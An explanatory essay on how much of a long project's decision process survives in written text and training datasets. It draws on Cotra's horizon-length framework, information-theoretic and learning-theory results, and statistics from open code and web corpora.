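# How much of the process of long projects is recorded in human-written text

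## What process information is and why its amount matters

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, acquire most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Finished programs and scientific papers are easy to find, but the months of choices, failed attempts and changes of plan behind them may be recorded only in part, or only in private. How much of that record exists matters for AI forecasting because it bears on whether a model can learn to run a long project from text or must practise long projects one after another.

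### An example project

Suppose four programmers spend six months building a data-storage program, which other programs use to save and fetch records. In the first weeks they choose between two layouts. One adds each new record to the end of a file, which makes saving fast. The other keeps the records sorted, which makes finding them fast. They pick the first. In the second month they find in a test that searches slow down badly once the file is large, and one programmer spends three weeks on an index that never works. In the fourth month a likely customer asks for a guarantee that no record will be lost in a power cut. The team drops a planned feature to make time for that work, and releases the program at the end of the sixth month.

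The project's records include the final code, a page of release notes, and a history of about nine hundred commits (a commit is one saved change to a program, stored with a short message), many with messages like "fix test". The larger changes also have pull requests, which contain the proposed changes and the discussion about accepting them. Thousands of chat messages are stored on the company's server. The design document from week two still describes the feature that the team dropped. The failed index existed only on one programmer's laptop, and the programmer has deleted it. The real reason for the choice of layout, mentioned only in a phone call, was that someone had once had a bad experience with the other kind.

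The code and the release notes are finished output, which is what a project delivers at the end. Process information is a record of the intermediate steps, including the options the team weighed, the attempts that failed, the reasons for choices, and the changes of plan. The phone call was part of the process, but nobody recorded it, so it added no process information. Finished output can also contain process information. For example, a comment in the final code that explains an odd workaround preserves a reason, and a leftover setting for the missing feature hints at a change of plan.

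Building the program is a long-horizon task, meaning that its success becomes clear only after weeks or months of linked decisions. The layout looked right for a month and doubtful for the next, and whether it was right overall depended on future customers.

### Learning from text and learning from scores

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Release notes of 600 words contain about 800 tokens, so they yield about 800 corrections. Nobody has to grade the predictions, because the text contains the answers. Text is also plentiful. OpenAI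 trained its 2020 model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read, according to *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report on when transformative AI (AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution) might become affordable to train.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a whole attempt at a task, such as a program or a proof, and receives a score, for example from a test or by comparison with a known answer. Training then makes the steps of high-scoring attempts more likely. The essay *bits per sample* compares this with pretraining, which gives a signal on every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives a single reward after an attempt that runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

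*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that a prediction over a vocabulary of V tokens can carry up to log V bits of information, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit for the entire attempt. A model can't retain the full 17 bits per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, estimates that GPT-4, with about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 10<sup>13</sup> training tokens, has room for roughly 3 bits per token. At that rate, 100,000 tokens would supply some 300,000 bits as training text but at most one bit as a pass-or-fail attempt.

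A single score also doesn't show which steps led to it. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a study of AI agents on puzzles and web navigation, notes that more steps make it harder to work out which earlier decisions led to success or failure. If the storage program found no customers, the layout, the three lost weeks and the dropped feature would all get the same score of zero.

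### Effective horizon length

Cotra proposed measuring this difficulty by effective horizon length, which is "how much data the model must process (on average)" before its trainers can judge, with a chosen degree of certainty, whether a small change has made it better or worse at its task. The unit is the subjective second, which for a language model is the time it takes to process what a person reads in a second. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts that at about three or four words. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces the passage containing Cotra's definition in full.

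On Cotra's definition, a task's horizon grows with its duration, and also when true signals of success are sparse, when the proxies for them are noisy or biased, when chance plays a large part, and when rare situations matter a great deal. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra reduced the idea to what counts as one data point. It may be a single word that a model predicts and then checks, a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour on a maths problem followed by a look at the back of the book. At the extreme, it is an animal's whole life, which ends with or without offspring. For the storage program, one data point is six months.

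In the same conversation with Filan, Cotra distinguished horizon from noise. An image classifier whose trainers reveal the right answer only one time in ten needs many more images, but it can process them in parallel. The result of making a pot of coffee is easy to judge, but only after the steps have been done in sequence. Trainers can shorten the horizon by rewarding partial progress if they know what good progress looks like. They know this for coffee, but it is harder to say whether three weeks on a failing index counts as progress.

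The horizon enters Cotra's estimate of training cost as a plain multiplier:

training computation = F × H × (K × P<sup>α</sup>)

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of data points that a model of that size needs, with K and α taken from experiments on how data requirements grow with size. Cotra's worked example uses 1,700 and 0.8 for a model that can pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, with a horizon of one hour, about 3 billion parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> operations per subjective second. The total is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or $200 million at a generous 2020 price. If only H changes, the cost changes in proportion, falling below $60,000 for a one-second horizon and reaching $200 billion for a horizon of 1,000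 hours, about six months of full-time work. The prices are long out of date, but the ratios do not depend on them.

Cotra's median estimate of the computation needed to train a transformative model was about 10<sup>31</sup> operations if the horizon runs from a second to some 17 minutes, and about 10<sup>38</sup> if its typical length is a year. Cotra thought every horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called it the biggest source of uncertainty in this part of the forecast. Money is also not the only obstacle, since a model cannot practise by founding a billion companies. AI Futures Project observes that a billion video games do not exist to practise on, and that playing that many for ten hours each would take ten billion hours.

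The forecast as a whole was too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, finds its median date in the 2050s no longer plausible, mainly because Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year and they improved by nearer 200 percent. The essay adds that the choice of horizon made little difference over the twelve orders of magnitude the forecast had to cross. That finding concerns dates and doesn't change the relative resources needed for second-long and month-long feedback. The essay also doubts that advanced AI needs year-long horizons at all, since most projects divide into shorter pieces and people at AI labs hand work on to one another. This argument has some merit, but a successor who takes over the storage program in month four depends on what the predecessor wrote down.

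### The shortcut through text

The hope is that training won't require many six-month attempts, because pretraining will supply most of the skill and a little long-horizon practice will supply the rest. Cotra listed this as one of three views on how the horizons of many sub-skills average out. On this view, predicting text builds concepts that carry over to other work with very little extra training, so the effective horizon stays short. A rival view is that a fixed share of training must go to long-horizon skills. If that share is 1 percent and those skills have a one-year horizon, the average cannot fall below three and a half days.

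The remaining view lies between the other two. It gives a share q of the training data to the shortest skills, the same share of what is left to skills ten times longer, and so on from one second up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. In effect, q represents how well short-horizon learning transfers to long tasks, and in 2020 Cotra did not know its value. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved toward the first view, giving significant weight to the possibility that a model needs reinforcement learning on many orders of magnitude less data than its pretraining took.

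Later experience with reinforcement learning partly supports this. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfection in a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. It argues that this is possible because the one bit from a score is entirely about success at the task, while most of what a model learns from a passage in pretraining concerns incidental wording. But it also argues that so few bits can move a model only a short way from its pretrained state, so the model must already have something close to the skill. The model must also succeed now and then, because a pass-or-fail score carries a full bit when half of attempts pass, but only about a hundredth of a bit on average when one in a thousand does.

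*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some evidence that practice on short tasks carries over, since agents trained on them could often handle longer and harder tasks with no further training. The tasks were Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation, where a long instance calls for many of the same moves as a short one. It is less clear what short task would give practice at deciding, in the fourth month of a project, which feature to give up.

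The shortcut works only if the text contains the skill. Cotra's example of learning by imitation is customer service, where a developer can train a model on call transcripts, which record nearly every step of the job in order. No such transcript exists for the storage program, and training on its release notes would only give a model practice in writing release notes. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, ordinary internet text has too few examples of a model-like agent acting step by step towards a goal, so developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model reads text chosen to resemble the behaviour they want. For six-month projects, someone would first have to find or create that text.

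### Three tests for a record

Whether a model can learn from a given step of a project through text depends on whether someone wrote the step down, whether that writing reached a training collection (the body of text that a developer assembles for a model to read), and whether it appears there in order and connected to the rest of its project. The materials left over from the storage program differ widely on these points, even if the team publishes its code.

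| What the project left | Written down? | In a training collection? | In order and connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code and release notes | Yes | Probably | Only the end state |
| Commits and pull requests | Yes, often tersely | Possibly | In order, if the collection keeps the history |
| Chat messages | Yes | No, they are private | In order, mixed with everything else |
| Early design document | Yes | Only if someone posts it | No; it contradicts the final code |
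| Failed index | Yes, then deleted | No | No |
| Reason for the layout | No | No | No |

Losses at the three points multiply. If the team writes down a third of its decisions and a tenth of that writing becomes public, one decision in thirty is available, without accounting for whether the pieces still fit together. The remedies also differ. A developer can buy chat logs, or join scattered pieces by date and name, but cannot buy a reason that nobody recorded or that its owner could not put into words (tacit knowledge). The developer can only infer such a reason from its results or learn it again through practice.

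Some researchers think text is mostly finished outputs, which teach a model what good results look like but little about how to reach them. Others think text contains enough traces of the work, in code histories, discussions and written recollections, for a model to learn how projects run. The answer may vary by field. Cotra suggested in 2022 that most of the reasoning behind a piece of code is, in some sense, visible in the code itself, whereas a biology paper does not contain all the thinking and experimentation that went into it. The storage program only partly fits this. Its code shows that new records go to the end of the file, but not that three weeks were spent on an index.

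## Theoretical arguments about learning a process from its results

Teams that worked in quite different ways could have written the same storage program. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, limits how much anyone can infer from the finished program about how its team worked.

### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as a translation of a translation depends on the original only through the first translation. The data-processing inequality then holds:

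I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Copying Y, summarising it or training a model on it cannot add information about X. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, apply the inequality to models that learn from their own output. It applies equally to a project, where the chain is longer:

I(process; model) ≤ I(process; training collection) ≤ I(process; published text) ≤ I(process; private records)

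*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality in the same way to a chain that runs from everything relevant to a question, to the part a model sees, to the model's internal representation, and then to its answer. Information lost at one step cannot be recovered at a later one. The chain for a project assumes that each stage draws only on the one before, so an interview in which a programmer describes the work from memory years later counts as another private record that became public.

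Suppose the storage team makes three independent choices, each with two equally likely options. It starts with either the append layout (new records at the end) or the sorted one, it later switches layouts or does not, and it either builds an index and later deletes it or never builds one. There are then eight equally likely paths, and 3 bits are enough to identify one of them.

| Stage | What it holds | Information about the path | Paths still possible |
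|---|---|---|---|
| Private records | Everything | 3 bits | 1 |
| Published text | Final code, and a history that shows any switch of layout | 2 bits | 2 |
| Training collection | Final code only | 1 bit | 4 |

A model trained on this collection can name the path that the team took one time in four, however large the model is.

More finished projects do not necessarily reveal more about the process that produced them. Suppose a million such programs are public and 80 percent of them use the append layout. Perhaps 80 percent of teams chose it at the start and nobody ever switched. Or perhaps 90 percent chose it, and one in eight of the teams using each layout later switched to the other. Both cases produce exactly 80 percent, so the finished programs cannot show how often teams reconsider a layout. Fifty complete histories would almost certainly be enough to tell the two cases apart.

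Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, proved a limit of this kind on recovering what a speaker means from the words alone. They split the uncertainty that remains once a listener has the words:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

M is the meaning, U the utterance and C the context, which includes who is speaking and what came before. H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that would remain even for someone in the room, and I(M; C | U) is what only the context can settle. The probability p of recovering the meaning then obeys

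p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H<sub>2</sub>(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

where |M| is the number of possible meanings and H<sub>2</sub>(p) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event of probability p. The amount of training text does not appear in the formula. The bound can be loose, since for the eight paths it allows about 63 percent where simple counting gives 25.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that the viewer can infer from the scene. They trained a small network on the internal activity of each of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, to predict which of twelve pronouns was intended. The theoretical ceiling on accuracy was about 93 percent. Choosing the pronoun in the line if there was one, and "I" otherwise, scored 85 percent, and the models did not do much better. In a second test, people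 had described one of three coloured chips to a partner. The ceiling for predicting a colour close to the intended one from the description alone was 70 percent, and no model exceeded it.

The experiment used each subtitle without the lines before it, so the subtitles are more like a commit message that reads "fix test" than a long design document, which supplies some of its own context. The unstated reason for the storage program's layout is a clear example of I(M; C | U), because only the people on the phone call could have known it.

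*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about business data. An insurance analyst may summarise a table of how claims grew over the years in one sentence, and no model trained on such sentences will recover the table. A user could give the model the table, but the paper argues that the model would still read it with habits learned from prose. This argument seems weaker for projects, because a company's chat logs are already prose and a model working inside the company could read them, though it would still need to have learned what to do with them.

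### What computation can add

The inequality counts information as if the reader had unlimited time to compute. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its only inputs were the rules and a learning procedure, both short to write down, so by classical theory the trained program contains almost no information, even though it plays better than any person. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power extracts from data, and shows that computation can increase it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had earlier defined information relative to what a given reader can compute, and found that processing can create this usable information. The classical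 inequality still holds. Zenil and colleagues describe conservation of information as a ceiling, and say that different methods give access to different parts of the information below it.

The order of data also affects how much a learner with limited computation can learn from it. Classical information is the same whichever of X and Y comes first, but Finzi and colleagues note that language models learn better from English in its normal order than from reversed text. This gives some theoretical support for showing a model a project's record in order, since shuffled commits may contain nearly the same facts but be much harder to learn from.

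A model with enough computation could therefore work out much that finished code implies but does not state. It could infer, or find by testing, that the append layout makes saving fast and searching slow. It couldn't discover whether the team had once built an index if the final code is the same either way. For many purposes it doesn't need to, because running a project requires a good path, which need not be the one this team took. AlphaZero became strong without any record of how human players trained. But it could play a whole game quickly, and the rules determined who had won, whereas the storage team had to wait for customers to use its product before it knew how well the design worked.

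### What prediction demands of a model

The best-known argument that text can teach more than it states comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) responds to the claim that a model trained on human text can become no more capable than the people who wrote it. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The writer only had to multiply two primes, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the product to predict what comes next. Similarly, it is harder to predict the result of an experiment than to observe and report it, and harder to predict a tired writer's mistake than to make it. Yudkowsky cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict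 text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

A project is such a causal process. A model can more easily predict the next line of the storage program's release notes if it has some idea of what customers ask for, what tends to break, and what teams drop when time runs short. If that is right, training on finished output steadily pushes a model to learn about the work behind it.

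However, training creates no pressure to learn the difference between two histories that assign the same probabilities to every token of a text, because a model that can tell them apart predicts no better than one that cannot. The deleted index in the eight-path example is such a difference. Yudkowsky's argument is about how much skill prediction can require, and the inequality is about which facts the text contains, so both can be correct.

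The order of information also matters. If the web page gave the primes before the product, a model would only need to multiply. Many scientific papers state their main result in the abstract, before the methods. A model that reads such a paper in order practises explaining a choice of method when it already knows the outcome, which is easier than choosing a method without knowing the outcome. In a lab notebook or a commit history, the choice comes before the outcome.

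In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky wrote that the training task is harder than being a human. Critics answered in the discussion under the essay that the human brain also predicts, from its senses, and that this task has no upper limit either. They added that a description of perfect prediction is little guide to what a real model will learn. For example, a perfect predictor of the internet would have to break encryption, and nobody expects training to produce that ability. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the essay only to rebut the idea that imitation caps ability at the human level. Read that way, the essay gives no estimate of how much a model learns about long projects from a given body of text.

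### Learning from answers and learning from steps

Learning theory, the mathematical study of how many examples a learner needs, offers a more direct test. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) study an unknown rule that takes a string of symbols and adds one more. The rule runs T times, and the last symbol is the answer to a yes-or-no question. One learner sees questions with only their final answers, and another also sees all the symbols in between. Both must then give the final answers to new questions.

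If the learner sees the steps, the number of examples it needs does not depend on T, the number of steps, provided the family of possible rules has finite VC dimension (a measure of how many different patterns of answers the family can produce). If the learner sees only answers, the family determines how the number of examples grows with T. It can stay constant, increase in direct proportion to T, or follow almost any rate in between. For a 500-step process, finished results might be as good as full records, or the learner might need several hundred times as many examples. Hanneke and colleagues also prove that no measure of the usual kind can distinguish the families whose growth is slower than proportional from the rest.

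Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, put a number on the value of the steps. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written intermediate reasoning of a model.) Suppose a learner has to choose among |H| candidate rules and wants its error rate to be at most ε, with a probability of at most δ of failing at this. From answers alone it needs about

(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With the steps, a quantity I replaces ε in the denominator. To find I, take a wrong rule whose error rate is above ε, and calculate the probability that it agrees with the true rule on both the steps and the answer for a random question. I is the negative logarithm of that probability, for whichever wrong rule is hardest to tell apart from the true one. Two rules may give the same answer 99 times in 100 and still take visibly different steps almost every time, in which case I is far larger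 than ε and a few worked examples expose the wrong rule.

In one simulation, the rules were simple machines that read ten symbols, moved between a handful of states, and accepted or rejected the string. Each example that showed the states was worth about 600 that didn't. In another, a rule computed the next symbol from a weighted sum of the previous eight and repeated this sixteen times. Each example that showed these steps was worth only about 5 or 6 that didn't. The figures for these two toy problems differ about a hundredfold, so they give little basis for guessing the figure for a software project.

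In the same paper's simulation, a learner shown only the first part of each sequence of states still got most of the benefit. A history that stops halfway could therefore be quite useful, though the simulated records were accurate as far as they went. Another result in the paper is that if none of the candidate rules can reproduce the recorded steps, a learner that tries to match them may learn nothing, even though it could have learned the answers by ignoring the steps. An account that someone tidied up afterward might mislead a model in this way.

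These theorems apply to a fixed rule and a question with one right answer, and their results depend only on whether the answer is correct. A learner may reach that answer by different steps from the original process, which is harmless in arithmetic. In a long project, the steps take place in the world, and some depend on information that arrives along the way. The storage team could not have decided in week two to drop a feature to provide a guarantee that a customer asked for in month four. A model that has learned to write a finished storage program in one go has had no practice making such a decision, however good the program is.

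### Success over many decisions

Text can be useful without containing full records if it makes a good next step fairly likely at each point. Some attempts will then succeed, and reinforcement learning can strengthen what those attempts had in common. Projects with more steps need a higher probability at each step. If a project needs n decisions to go right, and each does so independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

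| Decisions | Chance that each is right | Chance that all are right | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 50 | 99% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.7% | 152 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 61% | 1.6 |

Suppose a project succeeds only if 50 decisions are all made correctly, and each decision has ten options, only one of them good. A model that picks at random succeeds once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts, so reinforcement learning has almost no successes to learn from. A model that has read enough to pick the good option 90 percent of the time succeeds about once in 194 attempts. That is often enough if each attempt takes ten minutes, but if each takes six months, it means about 97 years of project work for each success.

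Intermediate checks greatly reduce the work a model needs to finish a project. A model that gets each decision right 90 percent of the time gets through ten decisions without a mistake 35 percent of the time. If a reliable test follows every ten decisions, and the model can retry from the last point it passed, it needs to make about 140 decisions, including retries, to finish a 50-decision project. Without any test before the end, it needs to make about 9,700. However, it is hard to find a check in month two that reliably shows whether the project is on course.

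The formula can underestimate the chance of success. Real projects survive bad decisions, and if a project succeeds whenever at least 45 of its 50 decisions are right, a model that gets each decision right 90 percent of the time succeeds 62 percent of the time. Mistakes also tend to cluster. In the extreme case, a model either understands a project and gets everything right or misunderstands it and fails, so a 90 percent chance of understanding gives a 90 percent chance of success.

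Correcting errors helps most. If a model makes each decision correctly with probability p and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do lasting damage, the chance that a decision leaves a lasting error falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). At 90 percent accuracy, repairing nine mistakes in ten has the same effect as raising accuracy to 99 percent. The chance of making 50 decisions without a lasting error rises from 0.5 percent to 60 percent.

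People already disagreed in 2023 about whether language models can do this. In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader described the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that a model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in a long output it continues its own text, and each mistake takes it further from its training text. For example, a model commenting on a chess game might write that the queen was captured when it was not, and then continue as if it had been. Another reader answered that people make such mistakes too, and go back and fix them. The first reader had tried this with ChatGPT and found that asking it to check a move almost never led it to notice that the move was illegal, but telling it so sometimes did. This was one person's experience with an early system, but it fits the arithmetic, since an outside check raises r even when the model's own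 judgement does not.

Some mistakes are hard to catch because their effects appear late. Suppose five of the 50 decisions are like the choice of layout, each with a 90 percent chance of being right and impossible to repair if wrong. Even if the model catches nine in ten of its other mistakes, the project now succeeds only 38 percent of the time. Process information would be especially valuable here, since a record of how someone noticed trouble and what they did next can help a model raise r, the share of its mistakes that it catches. Finished output seldom contains such a record, because a repaired mistake no longer appears in the product.

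### A calculation of what pretraining saves

A rough calculation on an AI forum tried to estimate how much computation training on text saves. It uses Cotra's framework, in which the computation needed for training rises in proportion to the effective horizon length. If training a model from scratch on a short task takes 10<sup>13</sup> examples and an amount of computation M, then training from scratch on a task with a horizon 10<sup>7</sup> times longer, with the same number of examples, takes 10<sup>7</sup> × M. If the short horizon is one second, the long one is about 116 days.

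The calculation borrows a formula that researchers had fitted to models that first learned ordinary text and then learned to write computer code:

D<sub>T</sub> = 19,000 × D<sub>F</sub><sup>0.18</sup> × N<sup>0.38</sup>

D<sub>F</sub> is the number of examples of the new, long task that the model trains on, N is its number of parameters, and D<sub>T</sub> is the number of examples that its earlier training replaces. Because D<sub>T</sub> rises with N, a larger model needs fewer examples of the task. The calculation starts at 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters and multiplies this by a factor c to find the cheapest size.

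A model c times larger needs c<sup>0.8</sup> times as much pretraining text and c times as much computation for each piece of it, so pretraining costs c<sup>1.8</sup> × M. Transfer has to supply nearly all of the 10<sup>13</sup> examples, and setting D<sub>T</sub> to that number and solving gives D<sub>F</sub> = 7.74 × 10<sup>17</sup> × c<sup>−2.1</sup>. Practice on the long task costs 10<sup>7</sup> × M for every 10<sup>13</sup> examples, which makes the total

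M × (c<sup>1.8</sup> + 7.74 × 10<sup>11</sup> × c<sup>−2.1</sup>)

The minimum is at c = 1,163. Pretraining then takes about 3.3 × 10<sup>5</sup> × M and the long-horizon stage about 2.8 × 10<sup>5</sup> × M. The total, 6 × 10<sup>5</sup> × M, is about one-sixteenth of what training from scratch takes. Substituting this value of c into D<sub>F</sub> gives 2.8 × 10<sup>11</sup> long-horizon examples, down from the original 10<sup>13</sup>. With a horizon of 116 days, that is still dozens of four-month projects for every person now alive. The forum author had expected a reduction of a couple of orders of magnitude and changed their forecast little.

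The author also called the calculation "super bogus", for good reason. The constants 19,000, 0.18 and 0.38 come from one pair of tasks, and nothing suggests that they hold for others. The formula would also have to apply to a model of more than 10<sup>17</sup> parameters, far beyond anything researchers had measured. The results are very sensitive to the constants. With an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.38, the original model would need fewer than 200 million long-horizon examples without growing, and the total would fall to about 170 × M.

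The calculation also contains an error. A model 1,163 times larger uses 1,163 times more computation on each long-horizon example, just as it does on each piece of pretraining text, but the second term omits this factor. With the factor included, enlarging the model adds more computation than it saves. The plan that uses the least computation then keeps the original model size, and pretraining reduces the 10<sup>7</sup> by only about an eighth.

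The deeper problem is that the calculation assumes what it is meant to estimate. It treats transfer from text prediction to a task that gives feedback after four months as if it were the same as transfer from English to code. But English and code are both text, and a model gets feedback on every token of each. How well skills learned that way transfer to the four-month task is still an open question. Recent rapid gains from reinforcement learning suggest that transfer can be much better than the formula allows, but they came on tasks far shorter than a project.

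*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review from the research group Epoch, examines the assumption in Cotra's formula that training compute is proportional to horizon length. The review finds some theoretical support for this hypothesis, including a result that reinforcement learning needs proportionally more samples on longer tasks because its training signal gets noisier. But it tentatively concludes that the hypothesis is of no practical use for forecasting the compute needed to train transformative AI, because horizon length is too hard to measure and because methods such as transfer, or practice on gradually harder tasks, can reduce that compute by an unknown amount.

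In the comments on the review, its author describes two ways to estimate a horizon length. The first is to train many models on the task and fit a curve. Few organisations can afford this, and the published attempts disagree so widely that even OpenAI's early measurements for language were probably inaccurate. The second is to reason from how long the task's feedback takes to arrive, which probably gives too high a figure. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets a lot of useful feedback well before the yearly accounts, and nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter parts or how much each part matters. The author therefore recommends forecasting with a wide range of horizons and leaning towards the shorter ones, since much of the progress so far has come from turning long tasks into short learning problems. The review also proposes splitting training into phases, each with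 its own horizon, and estimating the cost of each separately, but its author had not yet tested whether that works.

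## Measurements of what training collections contain

*Seed-Coder* (2025), ByteDance's report on a family of programming models, notes that the companies selling the leading models disclose very little about their training collections. Most of what outsiders know comes from a few open projects that describe their collections in detail.

### Web pages, books and papers

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 3 trillion tokens released by the Allen Institute for AI. It lists the number of documents and tokens from each source, so dividing tokens by documents gives the average document length in each.

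| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2,479 | 81% | 660 |
| Code files | 411 | 13% | 2,000 |
| Reddit discussions | 89 | 3% | 240 |
| Scientific papers | 70 | 2% | 1,800 |
| Books out of copyright | 6 | 0.2% | 107,000 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 0.1% | 690 |

Four tokens in five come from web pages, which average about 500 words. That length is enough for the storage program's release notes, or for one programmer's account of one bug, but far too short to record six months of decisions. The average length of the papers is low because about four in five entries contain only a title and an abstract. Books are the only source whose documents are long on average, and they supply one token in 500.

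Averages don't show how much document lengths vary. Some web pages run to tens of thousands of words, and Dolma's totals don't show how much of its text is in them.

Other collections contain more long text. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020) describes a mixture of 22 sources, with the better ones repeated during training. In four of the sources, the average document is longer than 100 kilobytes, or very roughly 25,000 tokens. Three are sets of books, and the fourth is chat logs from support channels for Ubuntu, a free operating system. Together the four supply about 16 percent of the text, counting repeats, so the share of text in long documents depends largely on how many books a developer includes.

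Books are long, but few are records of a project. The Ubuntu logs are closer, since they preserve, in order, people's attempts to fix something, although a typical exchange probably ends within an hour. The Pile contains about half a million internal emails from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. US regulators published the emails during their investigation, and they make up 0.14 percent of the mixture. Researchers had access to very little other office correspondence on that scale.

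### Links between distant passages

A long document gives a model practice at long-range reasoning only if its early parts help to predict its later ones. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested this on old books from Project Gutenberg, using two models that could read up to 8,000 tokens at a time. The researchers varied how much of the preceding text the models could see and measured how well they predicted what came next. Text more than 2,000 tokens back improved predictions for only a small set of tokens, such as words the model could copy from that text. It did not help with predicting whole sentences. Distant text helped most in novels and less in textbooks and magazines.

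The result is a lower limit on how much distant passages depend on each other, because the two models, both from 2021, may have missed links that a better one would use. An average over all tokens also gives little weight to rare but important links. In a change to the storage program in month four, nearly every token depends on the lines of code around it, while perhaps a few dozen depend on the layout that the team chose in week two. Those few dozen are the ones that matter for learning to run a project.

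### Code files and code histories

Programmers leave more of a record than most people because their tools save each step. Much of it is public on GitHub, a website where they store and share projects. A GitHub project has code, commits, pull requests and issues (discussion threads about a bug or a request).

BigCode, an open collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face, released a programming model called StarCoder in May 2023. Discussions in issues made up about 7 percent of its training data and commits about 4 percent. Nearly all the rest was files as they stood when BigCode collected them. BigCode excluded commits that changed more than one file. If commits made up the same share of the code in a general collection like Dolma, they would be about half a percent of the whole collection.

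For the next version, BigCode drew on Software Heritage, a non-profit archive that preserves public code along with the commits that link one state of a project to the next. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that BigCode kept only the latest commit on each project's main branch, the line of development that a team treats as official. The collection would include only one of the storage program's roughly nine hundred states, and it would leave out the failed index even if the programmer had saved it to a separate branch. The training data for the largest model consisted of 528 million files averaging 3.6 kilobytes, or about a thousand tokens.

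BigCode also gathered issues, and then removed about half of them in several steps:

- It deleted issues with very short messages, under 200 characters, and cut the middle out of any comment longer than 100 lines.
- It deleted comments by bots.
- It deleted most long threads in which only one person had written, including any with more than ten entries, because these tended to be poor or to come from bots that the earlier filter had missed.

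Each rule makes sense for a developer who wants readable conversations, but the rules would remove the entire issue thread of a programmer who works alone and uses it as a work diary, with an entry every few days. Such diaries are probably rare, but they are among the few public documents in which one person records a long task while doing it.

A rule for plain text files has a similar effect. Lozhkov and colleagues kept these files only if they had names such as "readme", "notes", "todo" or "description", or names containing "requirement". The rule therefore keeps a to-do list, which often shows what a team meant to build, but removes a file called "decisions" or "lessons" unless its author wrote it in Markdown, a simple formatting language that the rule does not cover.

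The most useful addition was pull requests. For each one, BigCode combined the opening message, reviews, comments on particular lines and general discussion, and retrieved the code from before and after the change. Lozhkov and colleagues note that a pull request typically goes through several rounds of review and revision before a project accepts it. A complete pull request therefore contains a proposal, an objection and a response, in that order. But it covers only one change, and most decisions about which changes to make happen elsewhere.

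### Working through Seed-Coder's commits

According to *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance's team gave commits a larger role, collecting 74 million of them from 140,000 GitHub projects. Each project had at least 100 stars (marks of approval from users), 10 forks (copies other people made to modify), 100 commits and 100 days of maintenance. After removing duplicates and cleaning the rest, the team had about 100 billion tokens of commits in a training collection of 6 trillion tokens.

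That is less than 2 percent of the collection. Per project it looks generous:

- 74 million commits ÷ 140,000 projects ≈ 530 commits a project
- 100 billion tokens ÷ 140,000 projects ≈ 700,000 tokens a project
- 100 billion tokens ÷ 74 million commits ≈ 1,350 tokens a commit

Seven hundred thousand tokens is about half a million words, as long as several novels. The figure per commit is a minimum, because 74 million is the number of commits before the team removed duplicates. The more it removed, the longer the average remaining sample.

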